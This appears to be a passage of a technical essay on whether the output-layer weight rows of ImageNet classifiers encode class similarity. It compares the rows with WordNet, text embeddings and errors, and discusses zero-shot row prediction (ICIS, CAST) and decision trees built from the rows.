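Comparing the rows with a measure of class similarity from another source can help to rule out the backgrounds and labelling mistakes that several networks share, provided that the source doesn't share them too. Researchers mostly use four measures:

| Measure | Two classes are close if | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet distance | A specific category contains both | It ignores appearance and setting |
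| Text embeddings of class names | People use the names in similar contexts | They mix likeness with association |
| Human similarity judgements | People say that the two are alike | They are expensive and depend on the question |
| Confusion matrix | The network mistakes one for the other | It comes from the same network as the rows |

### What WordNet, text and people measure

Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, distinguish semantic similarity from semantic relatedness. Similarity depends only on the hierarchy of categories, so an orchid and a sunflower are similar because both are flowers, even though they look different. Relatedness includes any link in meaning. A deer and a forest are related, but WordNet puts them far apart.

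The length of the path between two classes depends partly on how finely WordNet divides each branch. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) lists the full paths for three classes. Counting the root, "entity", as level 1, golden retriever is at level 18, garbage truck at level 12 and coral reef at level 8. The truck and the dog share the category "whole" at level 4, so the path between them has 8 + 14 = 22 steps. The truck and the reef share only the more general category "object" at level 3, but their path has 9 + 5 = 14 steps. A garbage truck is closer to a coral reef than to a golden retriever by path length because WordNet has many more levels for dogs than for reefs.

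Switching to another WordNet similarity formula usually changes little. Brust and Denzler compared five on the CIFAR-100 classes and found an average rank correlation of 0.89 between them. Their five measures of visual similarity, which ranged from pixel differences to the errors of trained networks, had an average correlation of only 0.17 with each other, so there is no single "visual similarity" to check the rows against.

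The combined visual measure correlated at 0.23 with the combined WordNet measure, and shuffling the classes removed the correlation. These figures include each class paired with itself, but leaving those pairs out would lower 0.23 only to about 0.21. The two measures disagreed most about pairs of forest and animals that people often photograph among trees. Where rows follow appearance, we should therefore expect only modest agreement with WordNet.

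Text embeddings are vectors that a language model computes from the class names. They reflect how people use words, so they capture relatedness as well as similarity. For example, "ski" may be close to "snow" as well as to "snowboard". Ambiguous names are also a problem, because the model's input is the name alone, without the meaning the dataset uses.

Human judgements are the most direct measure of what people find similar. In a common task, a person sees three objects and picks the odd one out. A thousand classes form about 166 million triplets, so any study can cover only a small sample and must estimate the rest. The answers also depend on whether people see words or photographs. Brust and Denzler avoided visual measures based on human perception because people may not separate appearance from meaning.

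### Agreement with WordNet in 42 networks

Filus and Domańska (2025) made the largest comparison of rows with WordNet in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*. For each of 42 published ImageNet classifiers, they computed the cosines between rows and correlated them with WordNet path similarity. Spearman's correlation ranged from 0.08 for MobileViT-small to 0.375 for VGG19, and was 0.265 for ResNet-50.

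Most of these correlations are probably well above chance, and only the lowest are doubtful, because chance correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.03 in the earlier example of 1,000 classes with two unrelated tendencies. But the measured correlations are too low for WordNet and the rows to be used interchangeably.

The closest classes show why. This table gives some of the five nearest neighbours of three classes, according to WordNet and to the rows of ResNet101:

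| Class | WordNet | Rows of ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| tiger shark | hammerhead, white shark, electric ray | white shark, hammerhead, scuba diver |
| ski | lighter, pick, remote control | snowmobile, alp, ski mask |
| sleeping bag | mailbag, backpack, purse | mountain tent, stretcher, studio couch |

The two lists largely agree for sharks, but the WordNet neighbours for skis are nearly useless. One of them is the cigarette lighter, which has little in common with a ski beyond being a small manufactured object, so a network whose rows matched WordNet perfectly here would be harder to understand.

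Agreement with WordNet is also a poor measure of a network's quality. The two VGG networks had the highest correlations, although they are old and only moderately accurate. More accurate transformers tended to agree more with WordNet, but more accurate convolutional networks did not. Filus and Domańska suggest using the agreement to choose between equally accurate networks, which makes sense only for someone who wants similarities that follow a taxonomy.

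### Why errors are a weaker check

Researchers found class hierarchies in networks' errors before they looked for them in the rows. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) examined the confusion matrices of published ImageNet classifiers. A confusion matrix counts how often a network assigns images of each class to every other class. After they reordered the classes by similarity, more than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural objects and one for man-made objects. If errors were spread evenly, only about half would fall inside two blocks of similar size. Each block contained smaller blocks, and the order matched WordNet, which the networks had not used in training.

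A confusion matrix works less well for measuring the similarity of particular pairs of classes. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so a network with 80% accuracy makes 10,000 errors. Its 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, so at least 98% of the pairs have no errors at all. In 2020, Alsallakh and colleagues pointed out that a perfect classifier would have a confusion matrix that is empty off the diagonal, however similar some classes were. The matrix also records only the network's first choice, and frequent classes dominate it when class sizes differ. Alsallakh and colleagues proposed correlating the classes' logits over many images instead. On Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, this gave two large groups, indoor and outdoor scenes, which matched the dataset's taxonomy.

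Logits and errors share a more basic weakness as a check on the rows, because the network computes both from the rows. For classes a and b, the difference between the logits is

z_a − z_b = (w_a − w_b) · h + b_a − b_b

If the two rows are nearly identical, the first term is close to zero for every image. The network then has trouble telling the classes apart, whatever made the rows similar. Suppose pangolin and snow leopard have nearly identical rows only because both are rare. The network will often confuse them, and the confusion matrix will look like evidence of a relationship that doesn't exist.

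Errors are still useful for checking whether a similarity between rows matters in practice. Filus and Żarski measured this during training on Mini-ImageNet. For each error, they sorted the other classes by how similar their rows were to the correct class's row, and checked how far down the list the wrong answer was. Early in training, the wrong answers moved quickly towards the top of the list. Later they moved slightly back down, probably because the network had stopped making the obvious mistakes. The remaining errors included a dog hidden in a box, an ant among much larger objects and a wok labelled as a pan.

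When the list was ranked by WordNet similarity instead of row similarity, the average wrong answer late in training was about a quarter of the way down, compared with halfway for random errors. This is better evidence of a relationship, because WordNet is independent of the network. Brust and Denzler found a correlation of 0.39 between WordNet similarity and the errors of five ResNet-32 networks, higher than the 0.23 for their combined visual measure.

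### Similarity Depth

Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski combine the rows, WordNet and errors in one method. Its main score, Similarity Depth, is meant to show how specific the categories are that connect similar classes. The calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the cosine between every pair of rows and rescale the values to between 0 and 1.
2. Treat each class as a point, and each cosine as the strength of the link between two points. Optionally, use a clustering algorithm to divide the classes into groups.
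3. Within each group, keep only the maximum spanning tree. This is the set of links that connects all the classes without loops and has the greatest total strength.
4. For each remaining link, find the most specific WordNet category that contains both classes and note its level.
5. Average these levels.

A link between two dog breeds might score 14 or more, while a link between a garbage truck and a golden retriever scores 4. With 100 classes and no clustering, the tree keeps 99 of the 4,950 links, so the score depends mostly on each class's closest neighbours.

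Filus and colleagues trained eight networks on Mini-ImageNet and tried four clustering algorithms as well as no clustering. The networks scored between 6.66 and 7.70. Trees built from WordNet's own similarities scored between 8.39 and 9.05, roughly the highest to expect. Filus and colleagues conclude that the networks encode specific categories, because levels 7 to 9 contain fairly specific concepts such as "wheeled vehicle" and "vertebrate".

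This conclusion needs a lower reference point as well, and the paper doesn't give one. It reports no score for random rows or shuffled class names. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a dataset has 40 animals and 60 man-made objects. Two random animals share a category at level 9 on average, two random objects at level 6, and an animal and an object at level 4. A completely random tree would then score about 5.5. A tree that linked animals to animals and objects to objects, but was otherwise random, would score

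(39 × 9 + 59 × 6 + 1 × 4) / 99 ≈ 7.2

This is within the range of the eight networks' scores. The levels in this example are assumptions, so it doesn't show that the networks had learned only the broad split. But a network that had learned only that split could also score about 7, so a score of about 7 isn't evidence that a network distinguishes specific categories.

The missing baseline would be quick to compute. Filus and colleagues say that one score takes less than 0.1 seconds for 100 classes, so scoring 1,000 shuffles of the class names would take under two minutes. Shuffling names separately within animals and within objects would test whether the tree contains anything finer than the split between those two groups.

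The score also depends on the class list. Two retrievers can share a category at level 17, while coral reef shares none deeper than level 7 with any other class. Adding more dog breeds would therefore probably raise the score even if the network related the existing classes no better. The clustering algorithm also affects the score. DenseNet121 scored 7.36 with one algorithm and 6.66 with another, a larger gap than that between the best and worst networks without clustering (7.64 and 7.08). Small differences between networks are therefore not worth interpreting.

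To study errors, Filus and colleagues built a second set of trees from each network's confusion matrix and measured how many links these trees shared with those built from the rows. The two sets tended to share more links in networks with a higher Similarity Depth. Filus and colleagues suggest that this could make errors predictable from the weights, without test images.

The suggestion is plausible, but the evidence is limited to eight networks, and the rows themselves help produce the errors. A looser version of the overlap also counts two classes as matching if any chain of links connects them in the other tree. When the clustering algorithm finds only one group, every pair is connected, so this version gives any network a perfect score.

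### Rows and the meanings of class names

Méndez and colleagues compared rows with language instead of WordNet. They took the rows for the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes from BEiT, a vision transformer, and found each class's nearest neighbours among them. They then found each class's nearest neighbours among text embeddings of the class names and counted how many neighbours appeared in both sets. They repeated the comparison with image features averaged over 1 to 50 validation images per class.

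The rows shared more neighbours with the text than the averages did, for every number of images and for lists of 3, 5 and 10 neighbours. Méndez and colleagues also got better results with rows than with averages when training a small network to connect BEiT to a text model. Average precision in finding the right captions for photographs was 0.275 with rows and 0.186 with the same number of averaged image features.

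One likely reason is that training adjusts a row to separate its class from all the others, while an average includes everything typical of the photographs, whether or not it helps tell the class apart. The comparison also favours the rows because they reflect the whole training set, while the averages use at most 50 images per class. Averages over the training images, with the overall mean subtracted, would make a fairer comparison.

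The choice of text model also matters. These text embeddings came from CLIP, so they reflect captioned images as well as language. When Méndez and colleagues used BEiT's rows and a text model to recognise breeds of cats and dogs by name, accuracy was 78% with CLIP's text model and at most 36% with three models trained only on text. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-100, at 74% against 67%. A test of whether rows agree with language alone should therefore use a text-only model.

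Row similarity can also agree with text similarity because of labelling mistakes. Filus and Domańska found that the ImageNet folder for "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, contains many photographs of tigers, apparently because of the name. These images push the rows for tiger and tiger cat together, and the text embeddings of the two names are probably close as well because the names share a word.

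### Can rows be prototypes if they differ from image features?

Méndez and colleagues found that rows classify images well by direction alone, but occupy a separate region from the image features. For BEiT, using only the directions lowered accuracy from 82.71% to 82.10%. The average row and the average image feature vector were 0.1723 apart. When the researchers mixed the two groups at random, the distance between the mixed groups' averages was 0.0446 on average.

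Neural collapse predicts both results, though they seem to conflict. Collapsed rows line up with the centred class means, not the raw ones. Suppose two classes have the means (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the overall mean is (2, 2). The rows are then proportional to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average row is (0, 0), far from the average image, and the cosine between each row and its own class mean is only 0.45. Yet each row points exactly along the difference between its class mean and the overall mean, which is enough for classification. Méndez and colleagues also use neural collapse to argue that rows are prototypes, but their version omits the centring, which makes the separation look more surprising than it is.

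The separation of 0.17 is also small compared with the distance of 1.41 between two perpendicular vectors of length 1. The vectors were evidently scaled to that length, because the averages of two random groups of 1,000 such vectors would be about √(2/1,000) = 0.045 apart, which matches the chance value.

In many dimensions, even a small shift between two groups makes them easy to tell apart. BEiT has 768 features, so random vectors of length 1 have a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036, along any one direction. A shift of 0.17 is almost five times as large, so a cut-off halfway between the groups would sort about 99% of the vectors correctly. The near-perfect accuracy of the small network that Méndez and colleagues trained to separate rows from image features therefore adds little evidence of a deep difference.

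They tried removing the shift by subtracting the average row, adding the average image feature vector and rescaling the result to length 1. This didn't improve their classification or retrieval results, possibly because the network connecting images to text could already correct for the shift. A more direct test would be to centre the rows and the class means separately, then check how often the class mean closest to a row belongs to the same class. If it nearly always does, it is reasonable to call the row a prototype, as long as "prototype" means what distinguishes a class and not what its typical image looks like.

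### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When two rows are similar but their classes are far apart in WordNet, the main possible explanations are that the classes look alike, that they appear in the same scenes, or that the similarity is an artefact.

Shared scenes may explain why EfficientNetV2's rows for coral reef and rock beauty, a reef fish, are linked in the spanning tree, although the two classes share only the category "object" at level 3. Filus and colleagues searched the training images of each class for those closest to and furthest from the other class's row. The furthest were a reef photographed from a distance and a fish out of water, which suggests that the similarity comes from underwater photographs that show both. Coral reef is also linked to bolete, a mushroom, probably because both grow in clusters of similar shapes.

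This method is quick and often helpful, but a few extreme images can support almost any explanation. In another network, the row for robin is linked to the row for stage. Filus and colleagues suggest that this is because both classes have sky in the background and some musical instruments look like the branches robins perch on. They may be right, but the link could also be noise, and the images alone aren't enough to tell.

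It is best to test for an artefact first, using the earlier centring and retraining checks, because this needs the least new data. The training images also need checking for duplicates and wrong labels. For example, Filus and Domańska found that missile and projectile were the most similar pair in most of their 42 networks. These two ImageNet classes both show rockets and share some images, so their rows should be similar, but this similarity reflects the dataset rather than how networks relate different things.

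Separating the effects of appearance and shared scenes requires changing the images. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015), an early study of similarity between ImageNet classes, found that soccer ball and football helmet were close in a network's outputs but distant in WordNet. Both are round and appear on grass with players around them, so either explanation is plausible. One way to decide is to cut out the objects, paste them onto random backgrounds, fit a new output layer to these images, and compare it with one fitted in the same way to the original photographs.

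| Change | Similar appearance | Shared scenes | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed, loss and class counts | Similarity remains | Similarity remains | Similarity usually disappears |
| Random backgrounds for all classes | Similarity remains | Similarity falls | Result is hard to interpret |

If the cosine between the soccer ball and football helmet rows were 0.35 with the original photographs and 0.30 with random backgrounds, the objects would explain most of the similarity. If it fell to 0.05 with random backgrounds, the original backgrounds would explain most of it. The cosine will often fall between these values, because objects that share a setting often look alike too.

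The object outlines that Bersch and colleagues used for their composites would provide much of what is needed for this test. When they placed the objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds instead of scenes, accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than with the original photographs.

The test has two limits. Some classes, such as coral reef, alp and barber shop, are scenes, so there is no object to cut out. For these, one can erase the other class's object, such as the fish in a photograph of a reef. Fitting only a new output layer also leaves the features unchanged. If a feature responds to both fish and coral because the network learned it from underwater photographs, the rows may remain similar even with random backgrounds. Retraining the whole network on the altered images avoids this but takes much more computation.

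Randomizing the backgrounds would also test the agreement between row similarity and WordNet. White sharks and hammerheads are close in WordNet, look alike and nearly always appear in blue water, so any of these facts could explain why their rows are similar. If the rows of many related animals became less similar once the backgrounds were random, much of the apparent agreement with WordNet would come from shared habitats.

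## Testing whether row structure carries over to new classes and tasks

Row similarities can agree with WordNet because of a single broad split, such as that between animals and artefacts. Predicting the row of a held-out class and then recognising images with it is a stricter test. If the rows encoded only that split, the predicted row would be the same for every held-out animal, and accuracy across ten held-out animals would be about 10%, the same as guessing.

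### Predicting a row from a description

The method needs a vector that describes each class, such as a text embedding of its name or a list of attributes like "has stripes". It has four steps:

1. Divide the classes into training classes and held-out classes.
2. Fit a map from descriptions to rows, using only the training classes.
3. Apply the map to the description of each held-out class to get a predicted row.
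4. Classify images of the held-out classes with the predicted rows.

The simplest map is a matrix P. If z_c is the description of class c, penalised least squares chooses the P that minimises

Σ_c ‖P z_c − w_c‖² + λ‖P‖²

Let Z be the matrix with one description per row, for the training classes only, and W the matrix of their output rows. The solution, and the predicted row for a new class u, are

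P = Wᵀ Z (Zᵀ Z + λI)⁻¹
ŵ_u = P z_u

The penalty λ matters because there are often fewer classes than numbers in a description. With 40 classes and 512 numbers per description, an unpenalised P can fit all 40 rows exactly, but it relies heavily on directions in which the descriptions hardly vary. The penalty multiplies each direction's contribution by σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ is the singular value of Z for that direction. With λ = 1, this factor is 0.9 when σ² is 9 and 0.09 when σ² is 0.1.

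Rearranging the solution shows what the test measures:

ŵ_u = Σ_c α_c w_c, with α = (Z Zᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Z z_u

The predicted row is a weighted sum of the training rows, and the weights depend only on the descriptions. Suppose the training classes are leopard, tiger and fire engine, and jaguar is held out. The descriptions have length 1, and their cosines are 0.8 between jaguar and leopard, 0.5 between tiger and each of the other two cats, and 0 between fire engine and each cat. With λ = 1, the predicted jaguar row is 0.36 times the leopard row plus 0.16 times the tiger row.

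An image's jaguar score is therefore 0.36 times its leopard logit plus 0.16 times its tiger logit, ignoring biases. This works if jaguar images raise those two logits, even when the leopard and tiger rows are perpendicular. Suppose the leopard, tiger and fire engine rows are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the ambulance row is a multiple of the fire engine row. A jaguar image with the feature vector (2, 1, 0) then scores 0.88 for jaguar and 0 for ambulance. A network with fixed perpendicular rows could therefore pass the test.

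Accuracy on held-out images therefore tests the rows and features together. To test the rows alone, one can train an output layer on all the classes and check whether each predicted row is closer to its own class's trained row than to those of the other held-out classes. If the trained rows formed a perfect simplex frame, each predicted row would be equally close to the trained rows of all the held-out classes.

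### Image-free classifier injection

Wang, Ye and Gupta (2018), in *Zero-shot Recognition via Semantic Embeddings and Knowledge Graphs*, predicted ImageNet rows from word vectors, using a network that passes information between classes linked in WordNet. Christensen, Mancini and colleagues (2023), in *Image-free Classifier Injection for Zero-Shot Classification*, predicted rows without a graph linking the classes. Their method, ICIS, needs only the rows of a trained classifier and a description of each class.

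ICIS trains one small network to turn descriptions into rows and another to turn rows into descriptions. Each must also reconstruct its own input, which discourages the networks from discarding information. All comparisons use cosine similarity, so the lengths of the predicted rows don't affect the training loss.

Christensen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet101 on only the training classes of each dataset and used attributes as descriptions. When the network had to choose among the held-out classes, ICIS did far better than guessing:

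| Dataset | Training classes | Held-out classes | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (bird species) | 150 | 50 | 60.6% | 2% |
| AWA2 (animals) | 40 | 10 | 64.6% | 10% |
| SUN (scenes) | 645 | 72 | 51.8% | 1.4% |

Accuracy on the held-out classes fell to 45.8%, 35.6% and 45.2% when the training classes were also candidates. Part of the reason is that if the weights α are positive and sum to less than 1, the new class's score is always below the highest training-class logit, as long as that logit is positive. The jaguar row above would score below leopard or tiger on every jaguar image. This probably explains why COSTA, an older method that sums training rows weighted by how often classes occur together, got 31.9% on the held-out birds alone but 0.0% when all 200 species were candidates.

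How a method handles row lengths can therefore change this accuracy without changing how well the directions match. A basic version of ICIS trained with squared error also scored 0.0% on the held-out birds in full competition, and switching to the cosine raised this to 36.6%. Accuracy among held-out classes alone is the cleaner measure of row structure.

### Held-out ImageNet classes

To describe a classifier's features in words, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, trained a small network to map class names to rows of the output layer. Training takes about ten seconds. They tested the network by training it on 900 ImageNet classes and predicting the rows of the other 100.

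With ResNet-50, the new map's predicted rows classified 50.9% of images from the 100 held-out classes correctly when only those classes were candidates, and 33.3% when all 1,000 were. ICIS, given the same text embeddings, got 49.8% and 13.0%. The two methods are almost equally good at telling the held-out classes apart, so most of the difference is in how the new rows' scores compare with those of the old rows. But the new map was less accurate on the 900 training classes, with 66.8% against 74.2% for ICIS.

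Sammani and Deligiannis also tested trivial alternatives. Accuracy in full competition was 0% when every held-out class was given the average training row or random values, and 0.2% with an untrained map. These controls rule out a bug or a lucky scale, but they are easy to beat. A more demanding control would give each held-out class the row of the training class with the most similar name, so that jaguar gets the leopard row. Another would shuffle the training class names before fitting the map.

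The map was fitted without the 100 held-out classes, but the networks had been trained on all 1,000, so their features were already trained to separate the held-out ones. Christensen and colleagues avoided this by also leaving their held-out classes out of the network's fine-tuning.

Sammani and Deligiannis also tested the map on other datasets. They fitted it on all 1,000 ImageNet rows and predicted rows for the 365 scene classes of Places365. Accuracy was 10.8% for ResNet-50 and 19.2% for the transformer BEiT-L/16, compared with 0.3% for guessing. On DTD, a dataset of textures such as "striped", the same networks reached 14.4% and 20.3%. Some of what the map learned clearly applies beyond ImageNet's objects, though most predictions were wrong.

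### CAST and its error bound

*CAST* uses the least-squares formula directly, with λ = 1 and CLIP text embeddings. ResNet-50 was right 72% to 79% of the time, depending on the version of CLIP, when choosing among the ten held-out AWA2 animals. It was right 31% to 36% of the time on the 50 held-out bird species in CUB.

When training and held-out classes compete, results are usually summarized by the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two groups, which is low if either accuracy is low. On AWA2, CAST scored 60.9 and ICIS 51.6, but on CUB, CAST scored 46.9 and ICIS 56.5. The ICIS figures match those from 2023, when ICIS used attributes rather than CLIP embeddings as class descriptions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the descriptions.

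CAST also gives a bound on the distance between the predicted row and the row that training on the new class would have produced:

‖ŵ_u − w_u‖ ≤ η + δ + 2‖P*‖ρ_u + C

Here η is the largest gap between a row and its class mean, and neural collapse would make this gap small. P* is an ideal linear map from descriptions to class means, ‖P*‖ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and δ is its error on the training classes. C is the error from estimating P* from a limited number of classes.

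The remaining quantity, ρ_u, is the length of the part of the new description that no combination of training descriptions can reproduce. For jaguar in the earlier example, it is 0.59. A map fitted by this formula ignores that part. The bound includes a factor of 2 because it also allows for an error of the same size in the ideal map's output for that part.

The bound is useful mainly because ρ_u can be computed before collecting any images. Across four datasets, average accuracy fell as average ρ_u rose, and in AWA2 the blue whale had both an unusually high ρ_u and a poor predicted row. But four datasets and ten animals are limited evidence. With 1,000 training classes and 512-dimensional embeddings, the training descriptions will usually span the whole space, so ρ_u will be zero for every new class, however unfamiliar.

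The short form of the bound also leaves out C, which CAST drops partly on the grounds that the penalty causes little error when λ is much smaller than the smallest σ². But when there are fewer classes than numbers in a description, as in AWA2, the values of σ² average 1, so the smallest can't exceed 1. With λ = 1, the penalty can therefore cause a substantial error. The bound also relies heavily on the assumption that P* works for new classes.

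CAST compares predicted rows with trained ones, which is the more direct test of row structure. In its t-SNE plot, the predicted rows for dolphin, bobcat, giraffe and seal appear almost on top of the trained ones. Cosines between the predicted and trained rows would be much better evidence than the plot.

### Help from the text model and from close relatives

The choice of text model can matter as much as the rows. Christensen and colleagues also applied ICIS to a single set of rows, from a ResNet101 trained on ImageNet, using three kinds of text embedding. Accuracy on the held-out CUB birds was 6.0% with word vectors from Wikipedia, 10.2% with vectors based on ConceptNet (a database of everyday knowledge) and 27.8% with CLIP. A low score can therefore result from poor descriptions, and a high score may depend on what CLIP learned from images.

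In CAST, the wording of the class descriptions also changed accuracy by up to about 8 points, for example when "antelope" became "a wildlife photo of an antelope". Sammani and Deligiannis used text models trained without images, so their result can't come from a text model that has seen images of the held-out classes. Across four such models, accuracy in full competition ranged from 24% to 33%.

A good text model isn't enough to produce working rows, because the descriptions must also match how the classifier responds to images. But that match may be easy when the held-out classes have close relatives among the training classes. ImageNet has roughly 120 dog breeds, so holding out a random tenth of its classes would remove about 12 breeds and leave more than 100 for fitting. With the ImageNet rows, ICIS scored 86.1% on the held-out AWA2 animals, none of which is an ImageNet class. However,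 *Recognizing Unseen Objects via Multimodal Intensive Knowledge Graph Propagation* (2023) notes that 24 of the 40 AWA2 training animals are in ImageNet, so the map had plenty of similar animals to learn from.

ICIS had its worst result on CUB with the tree sparrow. Using the predicted row, the classifier correctly identified only 5% of tree sparrow images and mistook most of the others for other sparrows. This suggests that the map had learned what sparrows have in common but not how tree sparrows differ from the rest.

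A better design groups the held-out classes by their distance from the training classes. Wang, Ye and Gupta did this with the larger ImageNet, testing separately on classes within two and three WordNet links of the 1,000 standard classes. *Webly Supervised Semantic Embeddings for Large Scale Zero-Shot Learning* (2020) found that classes in WordNet branches with no training class were very hard to predict. Measuring accuracy among held-out dog classes alone is also useful, because recognizing that an image shows a dog doesn't help to tell those classes apart.

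### Turning the rows into a decision tree

Rows can also be tested on a different task, sorting images into groups of classes. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces the output layer with a Neural-Backed Decision Tree built from the layer's rows. The method scales every row to length 1 and applies hierarchical clustering, so that each class is a leaf and each merge is a branching point. The weight vector of a branch is the average of the rows of all the classes below it.

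At each branching point, the tree takes the dot product of the feature vector with each branch's weight vector, and a softmax converts the results to probabilities. A hard tree follows the more probable branch at every step. A soft tree multiplies the probabilities along the path to each class and picks the class with the highest product. Each branch's weight vector is an average of rows, so its dot product with the feature vector equals the average of the corresponding logits, and both kinds of tree can run on the logits alone.

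Suppose a leopard image produces the logits below, and the tree first separates cats from vehicles:

| Class | Logit | Average for its group | Probability of the group | Probability within the group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leopard | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| tiger | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| fire engine | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| school bus | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

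The hard tree takes the vehicle branch and ends at fire engine. The soft tree predicts leopard because its probability for leopard over tiger is near 1, while its probabilities at every other split are close to even.

### What the rows supply and what the extra training supplies

The best-known results of Wan and colleagues come from networks with additional training. They add a second cross-entropy loss, computed from the soft tree's probabilities, and increase its weight as training proceeds. This changes the features and rows to suit the tree. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet18 with soft trees:

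| Dataset | Original network | Row tree, no extra training | Row tree, extra training | WordNet tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% | 94.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% | 74.08% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 45.51% | 64.23% | 60.26% |

Without the extra training, the tree's accuracy drops by 14 points on CIFAR-100 and almost 19 on TinyImageNet, so the final accuracy is poor evidence that the original rows contained a usable hierarchy. The row tree's advantage over the WordNet tree is better evidence that it groups classes in a way that suits the network, assuming both trees had the same extra training.

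Even the 94.38% on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that the tree captures relationships between classes. In a fully collapsed network, an image has one high logit for the correct class and equal, lower logits for all the others. The group containing the correct class then has the higher average however the classes are grouped, so a random tree would make no mistakes. Averaging over a large group shrinks this advantage. If the correct logit is 15 and the others are 0, the average over a group of 50 classes is only 0.3, and small differences among the other logits can outweigh it. That may be why the untrained tree does so much worse with 100 or 200 classes. The natural control is a tree of the same shape with the class names shuffled, run without extra training.

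Wan and colleagues also tested whether the branches apply to new classes, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 and images from 71 animal and vehicle classes in TinyImageNet. The ordinary ResNet18 picked a class from the correct group for 66.1% of the images, and the tree with extra training chose the correct branch for 74.8%. For carnivores against hoofed animals, the figures were 51.4% and 67.8%. This second comparison probably favours the tree, because it has to choose one of the two groups, while the ordinary network can also predict "frog" or "truck".

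The branches don't always match their WordNet labels. One tree sent 88% of seashore images to a group of vehicles with blue backgrounds, such as ships. In a separate comparison, a WideResNet with 97.6% accuracy separated all animals from all vehicles, while a smaller ResNet with 93.6% accuracy grouped frog, cat and airplane together. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to accuracy, but they compared only one network of each kind, so it could also be due to the random seed.

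### Changing the rows directly

Another approach is to alter W in a trained network and measure how its accuracy and errors change. The simplest alteration, subtracting the mean row from every row, doesn't affect softmax predictions, so it can be used to check the code but not to test whether the remaining structure matters.

Keeping only the leading singular directions of the centred rows is a more informative change. With the numbers from the earlier four-class example as rows, keeping only the strongest direction leaves (1, 0, 0) for leopard and tiger and (−1, 0, 0) for fire engine and school bus. The network can still separate cats from vehicles but can't distinguish the two classes within each pair.

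If the leading directions hold relationships between classes, accuracy should drop later for superclasses than for individual classes as more directions are removed. Some of this will happen for any grouping, so the right baseline is random superclasses of the same sizes. Singular directions also depend on the arbitrary scale of the features, so the test is worth repeating with the leading eigenvectors of the covariance-weighted similarity S.

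Published results cover only parts of this experiment. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) used the singular vectors of the output layer to reduce a transformer's features from 1,536 numbers to 1,000. In a test of such a reduction, assigning each image to the class with the closest features gave 94.40% accuracy with the new features and 94.35% with the original ones. This is expected because 1,000 rows span at most 1,000 directions, and the other directions don't affect the logits. *Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?* (2025) compared output layers trained with different shares of wrong labels. Label noise mostly damaged the weaker singular directions, but above a certain level it also changed the leading ones. This suggests that the leading directions are more reliable, though it doesn't show that they group related classes.

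The third change gives every class in a superclass the same row, the average of the superclass, and measures only superclass accuracy. Replacing only one row is less useful. If the leopard row and bias become the averages of the other cats' rows and biases, the leopard logit becomes the average of the other cats' logits. This average can't exceed the highest of those logits, so the network will never predict leopard over all the other cats, however closely the classes are related.

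| Change to the rows | If they contain class relationships | If the grouping is an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average row | Softmax predictions stay the same | Softmax predictions stay the same |
| Keep the leading singular directions | More errors stay within real superclasses than within random ones | Real and random superclasses give similar results |
| Use one average row per superclass | Superclass accuracy is higher than for random groups | Real and random groups give similar results |

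The features can also keep errors within a superclass, so a positive result does not prove that the rows are responsible. Running the same tests on a network with fixed perpendicular rows would show how much the features contribute.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories*, found that one class's logit can often be replaced by a weighted sum of other classes' logits, if the sum doesn't have to be an average. They searched for combinations that matched the original logit closely and used as few classes as possible. In their six main examples, three or four other classes were enough, and overall ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points.

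Overall accuracy is a weak test because the replaced class makes up only 0.1% of the images. Accuracy on that class, which is more informative, stayed at 92% in a ResNet-50 example but fell from 84% to 72% in a ResNet-18 example.

The combinations are also hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues approximated a ResNet-50's hamster logit by adding a Swin transformer's logits for broccoli, guinea pig and corn, each multiplied by 3.395. The network still recognised 94% of hamster images, down from 100%. The guinea pig term makes sense, but the broccoli term doesn't show that the networks represent hamsters and broccoli as similar, because a search through 1,000 classes can find combinations that fit for many reasons. Feng and colleagues also didn't centre the logits, so a vector shared by all the rows could affect which combinations fit.
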